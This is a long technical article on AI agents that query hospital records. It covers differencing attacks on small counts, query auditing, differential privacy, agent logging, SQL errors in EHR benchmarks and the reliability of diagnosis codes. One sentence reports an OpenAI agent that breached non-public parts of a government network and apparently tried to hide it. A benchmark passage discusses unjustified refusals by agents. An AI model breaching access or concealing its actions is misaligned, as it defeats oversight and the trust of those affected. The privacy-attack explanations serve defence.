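Erasing everything an agent remembers also creates a privacy risk. The agent might reveal a woman's age on one visit and her job on the next, without considering what the two disclose together. PrivMeSA can show the local model every message already sent about a patient, so that the model can take earlier disclosures into account. The hospital can keep the list of past disclosures with the patient's chart, under the same access rules, and still erase the agent's other notes.

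### Why a minimum count is not enough

A minimum count, such as the 11 that CMS requires for Medicare data, does not stop someone from subtracting one permitted answer from another, which can reveal a new fact about a person they already know.

Suppose a manager knows that the hospital has only one 58-year-old woman on dialysis. The manager asks the agent how many dialysis patients have been diagnosed with depression, and the answer is 12. The manager then asks for the number excluding 58-year-old women, and the answer is 11. Both totals pass the threshold, but the difference reveals that the woman has been diagnosed with depression. A higher threshold would not prevent this method, called differencing, because totals of 1,012 and 1,011 would reveal the same thing.

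An agent can also reveal small numbers without printing them. In one of ResDAC's examples, one table shows 200 white patients with diabetes and another shows that 4% of them have stage III cancer, so a reader can work out that 8 do. A description of how researchers chose their patients can also reveal a small number. If the researchers report that 2,000 patients had a certain type of tumour and 1,993 of them received a drug, a reader can work out that 7 did not.

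DataSHIELD has settings to guard against such attacks. By default it rejects any table with a cell that represents fewer than 3 people, and the data holder can change this minimum. Avraam and colleagues list 14 functions that a user could exploit to create two groups that differ by one person. These functions are available by default. The data holder can block them, but researchers also need functions that select and combine groups of patients for legitimate work.

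DataSHIELD's designers also recommend using a fixed snapshot of the data rather than a live database. On a live system, a person could ask the same question before and after a patient's admission and learn about that patient from the difference in the answers. However, answers from a snapshot gradually go out of date.

### Query auditing

Query auditing, which checks each new question against the earlier ones, can catch some of these attacks. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* distinguishes offline auditing, which looks for disclosures afterwards, from online auditing, which decides whether to answer each question as it arrives. An online auditor that had already released the total of 12 would refuse to release the 11.

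A refusal can itself reveal information. In an example that Shmatikov credits to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, a user learns that three secret numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. If the numbers are the lengths of three hospital stays in days, an answer of 7 doesn't reveal whose stay it was, but an answer of 5 reveals that all three stays lasted 5 days. An auditor that refuses only when the answer would expose someone would refuse in the second case, so the user could infer all three lengths from the refusal.

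One solution is to base each refusal only on the questions and answers that the user has already seen. The user could then predict the refusal, and so learns nothing from it. However, the auditor must then always refuse the question about the largest number, even when an answer would be harmless. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes an auditing method that is designed to avoid leaks through refusals for several kinds of query, including sums and maximums.

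Auditing is also difficult at scale. The number of combinations of questions to check grows quickly, and two people can each ask one question and compare the answers later. A hospital that audits each agent session separately would miss this attack even if the same person opened both sessions.

### Differential privacy

A system can make its answers slightly inaccurate instead of refusing questions. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) describes a server that adds random noise to the true answer before returning it. If the noise is large enough, the manager cannot tell whether the difference between 12 and 11 comes from the woman or from chance.

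Differential privacy makes this precise. Let x and x′ be two databases that differ only in one patient's data, and let M be the method that produces the noisy answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set T of possible answers,

Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ T]

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one patient's data can change the probability of any result. The data can multiply that probability by at most about 1.1 when ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε = 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise.

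Someone who asked the same question hundreds of times could average out the noise, so the system also needs a limit that covers all its answers together. This limit, called the privacy budget, is the maximum total ε for those answers. In the simplest accounting, the ε values for separate releases add up, according to slides from NIST, the US standards agency. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the budget to a sum of money that a designer divides among the parts of a system.

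The standard noise for a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 ÷ ε. If an agent divides a total privacy budget of 1 evenly among ten counts, each count has an ε of 0.1 and typical noise of about 14. That hardly changes a true count of 12,000, but a count of 12 could come out as 26 or −2. The noise is therefore acceptable in studies of common conditions but often too large for studies of rare diseases. It must be larger if the agent counts admissions, because a patient with three admissions changes the total by three.

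Differential privacy suits agents in one respect, because its guarantee can cover questions that depend on earlier answers. Lecture slides from OpenDP describe a filter that subtracts each query's ε from the remaining privacy budget and refuses any query that would exceed it. Its refusals depend on the budget and not directly on the patients' data, so they avoid the problem of the three hospital stays.

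Adding noise does not correct a badly written query. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) presents a method for making text-to-SQL models safer, and reports more accurate answers than language models combined with differential privacy at every privacy budget tested. The comparison counted each wrong query as if it had the maximum noise, so part of the gap comes from mistakes in the SQL. Training a model to behave safely also does not provide the kind of guarantee that differential privacy does. When a supplier claims to offer such a guarantee, a hospital can consult NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

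Differential privacy does not help when the agent summarises a single patient's history. A differentially private answer must be almost as likely with her data as without them, so an accurate summary of her kidney history cannot be differentially private. The hospital has to rely on access controls instead.

### Agents that nobody approved

All these safeguards depend on the hospital knowing that the agent exists. Imprivata, a digital security company, surveyed 250 health care leaders, and 72% said that people deployed AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department "at least occasionally", as quoted in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026). This shows that the practice is widespread, but it does not measure the share of agents that are unapproved. Imprivata sells products that control access, so it has an interest in the problem. In the same survey,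 28% of organisations already used agents in routine work and another 44% were testing them.

An AI tool can disclose patient information without anyone hacking it. In Ontario in September 2024, an AI note-taker joined an online meeting of liver specialists through a recurring invitation still in the calendar of a doctor who had left the hospital fifteen months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

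The hospital could have prevented this by removing former staff from invitations and blocking unknown software from meetings. A ban on unapproved agents is harder to enforce if staff have no approved tool that does the same job. Bettelheim notes that rural hospitals, with tight budgets and overworked staff, may need these tools most and be especially vulnerable to their risks.

### What the log must record

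When an agent uses a doctor's login, an ordinary access log may show only that the doctor opened 300 charts in a minute, not whether the doctor asked for them or whether the agent went beyond its task. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to the person it works for, and permissions no wider than that person's.

The permissions should also expire. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, suggests credentials that let an agent do a particular task only for a specified time. An agent that summarises patient 9000001 for a clinic appointment would have access to her chart only on the morning of the appointment. This would cause some delay when a doctor needs another chart urgently, so hospitals would need a quick way to extend access and record why.

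For each task, a useful log would contain the following:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Person responsible | The kidney specialist who made the request |
| Agent | Its own identifier, the model version and the tools available |
| Purpose and time limit | Preparation for one patient's appointment, until noon |
| Data read | Every query, with the patients and columns returned |
| Data sent | Messages to remote models and any web searches |
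| Result | The answer, who received it and what the agent saved to memory |

Even a complete log does not reveal every attack. Avraam and colleagues explain that DataSHIELD's log can help detect an attack that takes several steps, such as creating two nearly identical groups, because the commands follow a pattern. But a single command that exposes a patient looks the same as legitimate work, and the only remedy is to change or block the function.

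The agent must not be able to edit its own log. Bettelheim cites a Cloud Security Alliance report that in mid-2026 an OpenAI agent researching health spending in Australia breached non-public parts of a government network and appeared to try to hide what it had done. The log is itself sensitive because it contains patient numbers, search terms and answers. The hospital should store it separately, restrict who can read it and delete it after a set period long enough to investigate a complaint.

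## Checking that the query answers the question

A complete log shows a reviewer which query an agent ran, but the reviewer still has to judge whether that query answers the question. A database returns an error if a column name is misspelt, but it will run a query that counts the wrong patients without any warning.

### From Lopressor to metoprolol

Suppose a cardiologist asks an agent, "How many of our heart failure patients got Lopressor?" Lopressor is a brand name for metoprolol tartrate, a drug that slows the heart. The agent searches for the word the doctor used:

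```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM prescriptions
WHERE drug = 'Lopressor';
```

The result is 0 because this hospital stores drugs under their generic names. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) calls this value mismatch, meaning that the user's term differs from the one in the database for the same thing. An agent that replies "none" is wrongly treating a difference in naming as evidence about patients.

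A more careful agent searches the drug column for related names and finds "Metoprolol Tartrate" and "Metoprolol Succinate XL". The second is a slow-release form with a different brand name. Treatment guidelines recommend it for heart failure, so a cardiologist may well want to keep the two separate.

The request is also vague. "Got" could mean that a doctor ordered the drug or that a nurse gave it, and the order could come from any hospital stay or only from one with a heart failure diagnosis. The agent asks, and the cardiologist wants orders from the same stay as the diagnosis. The corrected query is:

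```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT p.subject_id)
FROM prescriptions p
JOIN diagnoses_icd d ON p.hadm_id = d.hadm_id
WHERE (LOWER(p.drug) LIKE '%metoprolol tartrate%'
       OR LOWER(p.drug) LIKE '%lopressor%')
  AND ((d.icd_version = 9 AND d.icd_code LIKE '428%')
       OR (d.icd_version = 10 AND d.icd_code LIKE 'I50%'));
```

The table gives invented results for this query and four others that the agent might have run instead. The middle three queries link the database tables by patient number.

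| Version of the query | Result |
|---|---|
| Drug recorded as "Lopressor" | 0 |
| Heart failure and any metoprolol, counting rows | 2,316 |
| Heart failure and any metoprolol, counting patients | 412 |
| Heart failure and metoprolol tartrate, counting patients | 268 |
| The same, with both in one hospital stay | 203 |

All five queries run without an error, but only the last answers the question. The count of 2,316 is so high because the join pairs each of a patient's metoprolol orders with each of their heart failure codes, so a patient with three orders and two codes contributes six rows. The 268 patients include 65 who had heart failure in one stay and metoprolol tartrate only in another.

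### Small assumptions, large errors

*EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mistakes by agents working on the full MIMIC-IV database. For one question, the agent had to count patients whose first hospital stay included a particular bowel diagnosis and kidney test, and whose next stay included a microbiology test. The agent started from each patient's first stay with that diagnosis and kidney test, even if the patient had been in hospital before. It counted 771 patients, but the correct answer was 250.

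In another case, the question was about the insurance of patients who returned to hospital at any later time. The agent counted only those who returned within 30 days, a common definition of readmission that the question had not mentioned. Its answer left out Medicare, which was tied for the most common type of insurance. A third agent looked up the codes for ileus, a condition in which the bowel stops moving its contents. It found codes from both revisions of the ICD but kept only those from the tenth, so it missed most of the patients.

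Some errors are open to dispute. An agent asked to count asthma patients who were later prescribed acetaminophen got 33 instead of 15. It used a broader set of asthma codes than the question specified, and it accepted any drug entry that contained the word "acetaminophen", whereas *EHR-Complex* required an exact match. In their test, Lee, Chay and colleagues instead tell agents to accept any entry that contains the drug's name, unless the user asks for something else. Either rule can be reasonable, so the person who asked needs to know which one the agent followed.

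### EHR-ChatQA

Lee, Chay and colleagues built their test, EHR-ChatQA, around whole conversations. They had reviewed query logs from a large medical centre and found that users often asked vague questions and used terms that did not match the database. They presented the test at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. It has 366 tasks, 185 on MIMIC-IV and 181 on eICU, a database of intensive care patients from many US hospitals. The tasks use the small public demonstration version of each database.

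A language model plays the user, starting with a vague question and adding details gradually. It has no access to the database or the correct query, so it cannot reveal the answer. The agent can ask the simulated user questions, list tables and columns, look for stored values that resemble a word, search the web and run SQL.

Many language models have memorised the layouts of MIMIC-IV and eICU and can write working queries without looking at the tables. The researchers therefore renamed the tables and columns, for example changing `prescriptions` to `medicationorders`, so that queries written from memory fail. This makes the test more like work in a hospital whose database layout has never been public.

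In 286 tasks, the user adds conditions one by one, such as a diagnosis and then a time limit. In the other 80, the user's next request depends on what the agent finds. A user might ask about a brand-name drug, learn that the database has no record of it, and then ask about the generic version without giving its name.

The simulated user sometimes broke its instructions, for instance by ending a conversation before it had mentioned every condition. Another model checked each conversation and reran those in which it found such errors. The researchers inspected 100 conversations themselves and found that this checker had missed minor errors in 9% and wrongly rejected 10%.

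Each agent attempted every task five times. Pass@5 is the share of tasks it solved at least once, and pass^5 is the share it solved all five times. The models in the table were current in 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Type of task | Average success | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | User adds conditions | 81.3% | 96.5% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | User adds conditions | 73.3% | 91.3% | 47.6% |
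| GPT-4o | User adds conditions | 64.5% | 87.1% | 35.3% |
| o4-mini | User changes course | 35.8% | 66.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | User changes course | 30.0% | 65.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | User changes course | 28.5% | 53.8% | 11.2% |

Pass^5 is the more relevant measure for a hospital, because a doctor who asks once gets only one of the five attempts and cannot choose the best.

The researchers also read failed attempts by o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an agent failed a task all five times, the most common cause (52%) was that it had not found every relevant name in the database, such as "Coumadin" for the blood thinner warfarin. When it failed only some of the time, 75% of the failures came from errors in the SQL, often because a change in the user's wording led the agent to drop an earlier condition. For example, after a question about patients with diabetes, the agent might correctly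 answer "How many of those are over 65?" but count everyone over 65 when asked "And what about their age, specifically over 65?"

### Repeating a query as a check

One safeguard is to ask the agent the same question again and see whether the answer changes. How well this works depends on whether failures occur at random or are concentrated on certain tasks.

o4-mini's failures were concentrated in some of the 286 tasks. Over five attempts at each task, it always solved 165 (57.7%), never solved 10 (3.5%) and had mixed results on 111. If it had an 81.3% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would solve about 36% of tasks all five times (0.813⁵) and fail about 0.02% all five times (0.187⁵).

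Repeating the question helps with the 111 mixed tasks, which o4-mini solved on some attempts but not others, because the user can see that the answers differ. If all five answers agree, the task must be one of the 165 that o4-mini always solved or the 10 it never solved, so agreeing answers are right at least 94% of the time.

For the 80 harder tasks, agreement among the five answers is much weaker evidence that they are right. The agent always solved 6 of these tasks and never solved 27. If it gave the same wrong answer each time on all 27, five matching answers would be right in 6 cases out of 33, or 18%. Its wrong answers may have varied, which would make agreement more reliable. But a doctor who has just asked about Lopressor cannot tell which kind of task it is.

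The attempts in EHR-ChatQA differed only because the simulated user phrased things differently each time. Repeating a question in exactly the same words is a weaker check. *EHR-Complex* repeated 783 questions this way. Its results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the best models in that test, imply that when the first answer was wrong, the second was also wrong about 86% of the time.

It is better to rephrase the question or have a different model write a query from the clarified request, but different models can still fail on the same questions. GPT-5.4 at two levels of reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all failed 954 of the 3,915 test questions in *EHR-Complex*. Reviewers examined 500 of those and judged 95% to be valid, so faulty questions explain few of the failures.

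### FHIR-AgentBench

Agents that read records through FHIR face a similar problem, because they have to know which type of resource holds a fact. Lee, Bach and colleagues listed the exact resources needed to answer each question in *FHIR-AgentBench*, so they could distinguish an agent that did not find the data from one that found the data but misread them.

The researchers took questions about single patients from an earlier SQL test, restored the original dates and drug names, and reran the queries to get the correct answers. They then compared five agent designs. The table shows the results for o4-mini, with each agent limited to a context window of about 32,000 tokens.

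| Agent design | Share of needed resources found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Writes one FHIR search | 43% | 25% |
| Fetches one type of resource | 58% | 22% |
| Fetches one type, then runs code | 58% | 33% |
| Fetches repeatedly | 71% | 20% |
| Fetches repeatedly and runs code | 68% | 50% |

Fetching repeatedly helped the agent find more of the data, but its answers did not improve until it could also run code to filter and count. With repeated fetching and code, the other three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B) scored between 44% and 47%.

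Even the 50% score overstates how well the best agent finds data, because 24% of the questions have no matching data and an agent can get those right by failing to find anything. The best agent answered 74% of those correctly, which implies a score of only about 43% on the rest. Its score on questions that depended on medication records was 14%.

In several failures, the agent reported finding no data when the database contained it. One agent had to count how often staff had recorded a patient's output from an ostomy, a surgical opening that drains into a bag. It searched the procedures and answered 0, but the 68 measurements were stored as observations. Another agent reported that a patient had no prescriptions for famotidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid. It had retrieved the prescription, but the drug's name was in a separate resource that the prescription referred to. Newer models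 can make similar mistakes. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 described a patient as not taking an acid-reducing drug that was in the chart.

### Results with later models

Scores on *FHIR-AgentBench* have risen since 2025, mostly through training. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) reports 51.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and 58.7% for GLM-5. Reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, which is small enough for a hospital to run itself, from 19.7% to 76.7%. The trained model solved 79.7% of questions at least once in five attempts, only 3 percentage points above its average. Nearly all its remaining errors were therefore on questions it never got right, so asking again would seldom reveal them.

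Two tests on the full MIMIC-IV database give results for models from early 2026. *EHR-Complex* contains questions about single patients and about groups of patients. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) pairs questions that are answerable from the database with nearly identical ones that are not.

| Model | One patient | Groups of patients | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
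|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 45% | 78% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 41% | 83% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 18% | 63% | 26% |

The first two columns are averages across six clinical topics in *EHR-Complex*, and the last two come from *EHR-RobustGym*, which ran Claude with extended reasoning switched off. Stronger models have appeared since, so the exact scores are out of date. The gap between scores for single patients and for groups is likely to last longer, because a group query applies the same assumption to every patient and the total doesn't show which patients were wrongly included.

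### When the agent should decline

The unanswerable questions in *EHR-RobustGym* look reasonable and use columns that exist. In one pair, the answerable version asked for a patient's earliest potassium result in the second hospital stay, which included a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). The other version said "first" instead of "second", but the first stay had no such diagnosis. GPT-5.4 detected the discrepancy but still answered with the potassium result from the second stay. Pointing out the false premise and offering that result separately would have been more helpful.

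An agent got credit for declining a question only if its searches had shown why no answer was possible. GPT-4.1 declined 81% of the unanswerable questions, but its searches justified only 35% of those refusals. A hospital that measures only how often an agent declines would count the unjustified refusals as caution too.

About a quarter of the unanswerable questions had an answer in the database, but only one to four patients qualified. The agents were told to withhold such results to protect privacy. GPT-5.4 correctly declined to answer 72% of the group questions where no patients qualified, but only 22% of those where one to four did. Without these small groups, its score on unanswerable questions would have been about 68% instead of 56%. A hospital should therefore enforce its minimum patient count in software outside the model.

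Asking the agent to be careful helps little. When the researchers added an instruction to check for supporting evidence, Claude's score on unanswerable questions rose by 6 percentage points and Gemini's by 3, while GPT-5.4's fell slightly. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), which tests FHIR agents on matched patient charts, found that guidance improved overall success but made agents worse at recognising when the evidence was insufficient.

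Training works better, but it can make a model decline too often. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's score from 6% to 63% on unanswerable questions and from 12% to 70% on answerable ones. But a smaller model trained only on examples of declining answered none of the answerable questions correctly. Anyone who tests an agent's refusals should include both kinds of question, as Qiao, Jin and colleagues did.

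### Checks before anyone relies on the answer

The agent should show its query with a plain description of what it counted. For the cardiologist, the description could read, "203 patients had an order for metoprolol tartrate during a stay with a heart failure code. This count uses only orders and excludes metoprolol succinate." A doctor who cannot read SQL can still object to any part of that description. But the description might match the request better than it matches the query, so someone who reads SQL should check it against the query.

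The next step is to run the query on patients for whom staff already know the correct answer from reading the charts. These should include patients whom a faulty query would get wrong. The invented patient 9000001 has a heart failure code from her second stay. If her only order for metoprolol tartrate came from her first stay, the correct query leaves her out, but a query that links the tables by patient number counts her. One patient whose first qualifying stay was not her first stay overall could also have exposed the error behind the count of 771.

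Counts should also add up. In the invented hospital, 412 heart failure patients had some form of metoprolol and 268 had the tartrate form, so a separate query for patients who had only the succinate form should return 144. Adding a requirement to a query should never increase the number of patients. If a hospital's count of heart failure patients is zero before October 2015, when US hospitals changed to the tenth revision of the ICD, the query has probably left out the older codes. The agent can run these comparisons automatically, but the intermediate counts should stay inside the secure system to prevent differencing.

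When a query returns nothing, the agent should confirm that it ran properly, that the name or code exists in the column, and that the same query finds a patient known to have the drug or diagnosis. The tool that reads the data may also have failed. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) tested 100 *FHIR-AgentBench* questions under each of five kinds of tool fault, making 500 cases. The model GPT-OSS answered 133 correctly without protection and 187 with a guard called MedGuard. Two of the four models tested showed no clear benefit from the guard.

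If the result is still empty after these checks, the agent can report that it found no order for metoprolol in this hospital's prescriptions table. It cannot conclude that the patient never took the drug, because another hospital or a family doctor may have prescribed it.

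## Judging an inferred diagnosis when the record is incomplete

The cardiologist's corrected query counts patients who have a heart failure code, but better SQL cannot establish whether those patients have heart failure. A record contains what staff had a reason to enter, so an agent can retrieve every entry correctly and still draw a false conclusion about a patient's health.

### What a diagnosis code shows

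A code can enter the record before anyone has made the diagnosis. *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement* (Kang, Tseng and Wei, 2026) compared codes for 23 conditions with patients' full charts at the University of California, Los Angeles. On average, 90% of patients with at least one code for a condition had the condition. The share was 63% for an overactive thyroid, 75% for osteoporosis and 79% for aortic aneurysm.

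Many record systems require doctors to attach a diagnosis to every test they order, and no code exists for a disease that is still under evaluation. A woman sent for a bone scan can therefore receive an osteoporosis code before she is scanned. Codes can also come from results read out of context, such as a drug screen that detects amphetamines in a patient taking prescribed medication for attention deficit disorder.

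Requiring a second code raised the average from 90% to 94% but excluded 38% of the patients. Kang and colleagues reviewed only 20 charts for each version of each definition, so the figures for single conditions are rough. A result of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true share of about 51% to 91%.

Codes for complex conditions can be much less accurate. Klusty, Solie and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records*, selected 100 patients whose codes indicated a traumatic spinal cord injury. They report that chart review confirmed the injury in only 51%, although the counts in their results imply 61%. Codes for exact diagnoses also tend to be less reliable than codes for broad ones. *Diagnostic accuracy in the Swedish national patient register* reports an accuracy of 96% for codes indicating any dementia but 64% for Alzheimer's disease,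 so an agent that finds an Alzheimer's code is less likely to be wrong if it reports dementia.

Codes also miss many patients. A review cited in *Quantifying Time to Diagnosis of CKD in the United States* covered 19 validation studies of codes for chronic kidney disease. In the median study, 78% of coded patients had the disease, but the codes found only 41% of the patients who had it.

This affects how much an agent can conclude from the missing code for end-stage kidney disease in the record of the invented patient 9000001. Severe disease is more likely to have a code. *The Underdiagnosis of Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that, in German data, 87.7% of patients whose kidney function was in the end-stage range had some code for chronic kidney disease. About one in eight had none, so the missing code is weak evidence that she does not have the disease.

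### Tests that follow suspicion

Doctors order tests because they suspect something, so the order itself gives information about the patient. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 types of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with whether the patient survived the next three years. For 118 of 174 tests, timing (the hour, the day of the week and how often doctors ordered the test) predicted survival better than the result did.

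In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict new diagnoses from the blood tests of 3,905 cancer patients. Its average AUC was 73, where 50 is chance. A model given only the number of measurements and the period they spanned, without the results, reached 65. Some tests were probably part of the investigation that led to the diagnosis. When the researchers excluded diagnoses recorded within 90 days of the tests, the AUC fell by 3 to 6 points for most groups of conditions. An agent that infers kidney disease from several kidney tests in a short period may likewise be repeating a doctor's suspicion.

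Doctors usually convert creatinine into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which measures how much blood the kidneys filter. Patient 9000001's three creatinine results give eGFRs of about 32, 17 and 7 for a 58-year-old woman. *Coded and uncoded chronic kidney disease* recommends looking for undiagnosed disease by searching for two eGFR results below 60 at least 90 days apart. Her first two eGFRs are 251 days apart and meet that rule, which supports the code for stage 3 disease, although pneumonia and heart failure may have lowered both.

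Her eGFR of 7 is in the end-stage range, which begins below 15, but it was measured during her hospital stay with sepsis. *Uncoded chronic kidney disease prevalence in secondary care*, an audit of hospital patients in England, notes that eGFR fluctuates during acute illness and can make kidney disease look more advanced than it is. The agent has no second result below 15 taken at least 90 days after the sepsis, which would be much stronger evidence of permanent kidney failure.

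### Missing visits and copied notes

A test result missing from the record may exist in another clinic's system. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* compared one American academic health system's records of older people with type 2 diabetes against their Medicare claims, which cover care from any provider. The health system's records contained about a third of the patients' visits, just over half of their tests for long-term blood sugar and nearly 70% of their deaths.

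*The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling* points out that it is often hard to distinguish a patient who does not have a condition from one whose diagnosis is in a record the researcher cannot see.

Notes have the opposite problem, because the same statement can appear many times. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analysed more than 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier notes.

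Copied text in patient notes can be incomplete or out of date. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, checked the copied passages in 173 notes by trainee doctors in an intensive care unit against orders, drug records and test results. They found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Most were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention. Another 58 were outdated statements, such as one that staff were stopping a heart drug, which they had since restarted. A single reviewer did the checking in one unit, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

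An agent should therefore not treat five notes that contain the same sentence as five pieces of evidence. It should find the earliest note that has it and check whether a later order or result contradicts it. If patient 9000001 returned to hospital and a doctor pasted in "Started dialysis for high potassium", the new note would not show that she was still on dialysis.

### Validating a rule that assigns a condition

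To measure how often a rule or an agent assigns a condition correctly, researchers usually have clinicians read a sample of full charts and apply written criteria, and use their answers as the reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the rule or agent flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. A doctor who reads a flag needs this last figure, which depends on how common the condition is.

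Suppose that 2% of 10,000 patients have a condition, and that the agent has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged patients have the condition, or about 27%. The false alarms outnumber the true cases because 5% of a very large healthy group is more than 90% of a small sick one. The general formula is:

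positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of flagged patients who have the condition from 27% to only 29%, whereas a specificity of 99% would raise it to 65%. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the condition, the original agent would be right about 82% of the people it flagged. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would get 95%, which would not predict its performance on a general ward.

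Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. The agent in the table is correct for 94.9% of patients, but a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for about 98%. In the study by Klusty and colleagues, a language model that searched 100 patients' notes for past strokes was 86% accurate, but the reviewers found strokes in only 3 of the 14 patients it flagged. They found six patients with strokes in total, so answering "no" for everyone would have been 94% accurate.

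If clinicians review only flagged patients, they can estimate the positive predictive value but learn nothing about the patients the agent missed. In *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network*, Gómez-Coronado-Martín, Chacón-García and colleagues (2026) reviewed 787 hospital admissions with a type 2 diabetes code and 781 without one, drawn from 4.7 million discharges. Two reviewers, who did not know which admissions had the code, independently checked laboratory results against standard diagnostic criteria.

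The code had a positive predictive value of 94.2% and a specificity of 98.5%, but a sensitivity of only 79.3%. To estimate sensitivity, the researchers had to weight the sample. Each coded admission represented about 1,170 others in the region and each uncoded one about 4,850, so a missed case counted roughly four times as much as a coded one. Without the weighting, they would have overestimated sensitivity. The code is therefore good for assembling a group of people with diabetes, but it is a poor way to count them because the researchers estimate that about 226,000 admissions of people with diabetes lacked it.

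*Identification of mental health and quality of life outcomes*, a review of studies using British family doctors' records, points out that the predictive value from chart review may be misleadingly high if doctors confirm a diagnosis by checking the same record that produced it. An agent and a reviewer who both lack patient 9000001's kidney clinic notes could agree on end-stage disease and both be wrong. For at least some patients, the reviewer should obtain outside records or later test results that the agent did not have.

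### When the model is right and the label is wrong

*Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (Goodman, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on 2,087 patients at 13 Maryland hospitals. Hospitals want to know who has recently lived in a nursing home or similar facility, because up to half of residents carry drug-resistant bacteria. At the 12 University of Maryland hospitals, the field recording where a patient came from identified only 33% of the residents whom human readers found in the admission notes.

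The researchers gave the notes to GPT-4 Turbo and asked whether each patient had lived in such a facility in the past year. After studying its errors at the Maryland hospitals, they clarified the instructions and tested them at Johns Hopkins, where all the patients had spent time in intensive care.

| Hospitals and instructions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
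| University of Maryland, original | 97% | 98% | 78% |
| Johns Hopkins, original | 96% | 93% | 40% |
| Johns Hopkins, revised | 94% | 96% | 52% |

The predictive values are much lower than the other figures because the human readers classified only 7.5% of the Maryland patients and 4.5% of the Hopkins patients as residents.

Many of the model's errors were faulty inferences from accurate quotations. It counted people as care-facility residents when they lived in independent retirement housing, or when their doctors had only recommended a future move to a facility. In one case a caregiver had found the patient confused in the morning, and the model took the mention of a caregiver as evidence that the patient lived in a care facility. The researchers checked 117 of the model's explanations, including those for every disagreement with the human readers, and found that all the quotations were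 accurate, so checking the quotations alone would not have exposed these errors.

The human readers also made mistakes. With the revised instructions, the model flagged 41 Hopkins patients whom the readers had marked as non-residents. When the researchers reread those notes, they concluded that the model was right about 35 of them. It was also right about two of the three patients it appeared to have wrongly marked as non-residents. With these corrections, the model's positive predictive value rises from 52% to about 93%, and the readers missed 35 of at least 81 residents.

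Goodman and colleagues did not adjust their published figures because they had re-read only the disagreements, and so would have missed any case where the model and a reader made the same mistake. Each Hopkins note also had only one reader. Klusty and colleagues similarly found that several of their model's apparent errors were omissions or wrong labels in the experts' annotations. A hospital that validates an agent should have a second clinician review the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the agent. That clinician should also review a random sample of the cases where the agent and the first reader agreed.

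### Evidence lost in de-identification

Goodman and colleagues used identifiable notes because doctors often refer to a care facility by name, and de-identification removes such names. If a note said that a patient "came from" a named nursing home, the de-identified version would have three underscores in place of the name. Other privacy measures also change the clinical evidence.

A constant date shift can move a January fever into July, so the agent cannot use the season to judge whether influenza was likely. The agent also cannot tell whether a case of pneumonia occurred before or during the COVID-19 pandemic unless the data include an approximate year, as in MIMIC-IV.

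The age cap has a smaller effect on estimates of kidney function. If a 98-year-old woman appears in the database as 91, the eGFR formula overstates her kidney function by about 4%, which matters only near a threshold. The agent should still describe her as "aged 90 or over", because 91 is a privacy code rather than her real age.

Software that removes identifiers from notes can also delete medical facts. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, measured this loss in 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and 204 Canadian referral letters to rheumatologists. They put invented identifiers into the texts, ran several de-identification tools and randomly sampled 500 words that each tool had wrongly removed or altered. A computer scientist and a physician then judged whether each change affected the clinical meaning, as when deleting "stop" from "stop smoking"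 reverses the advice.

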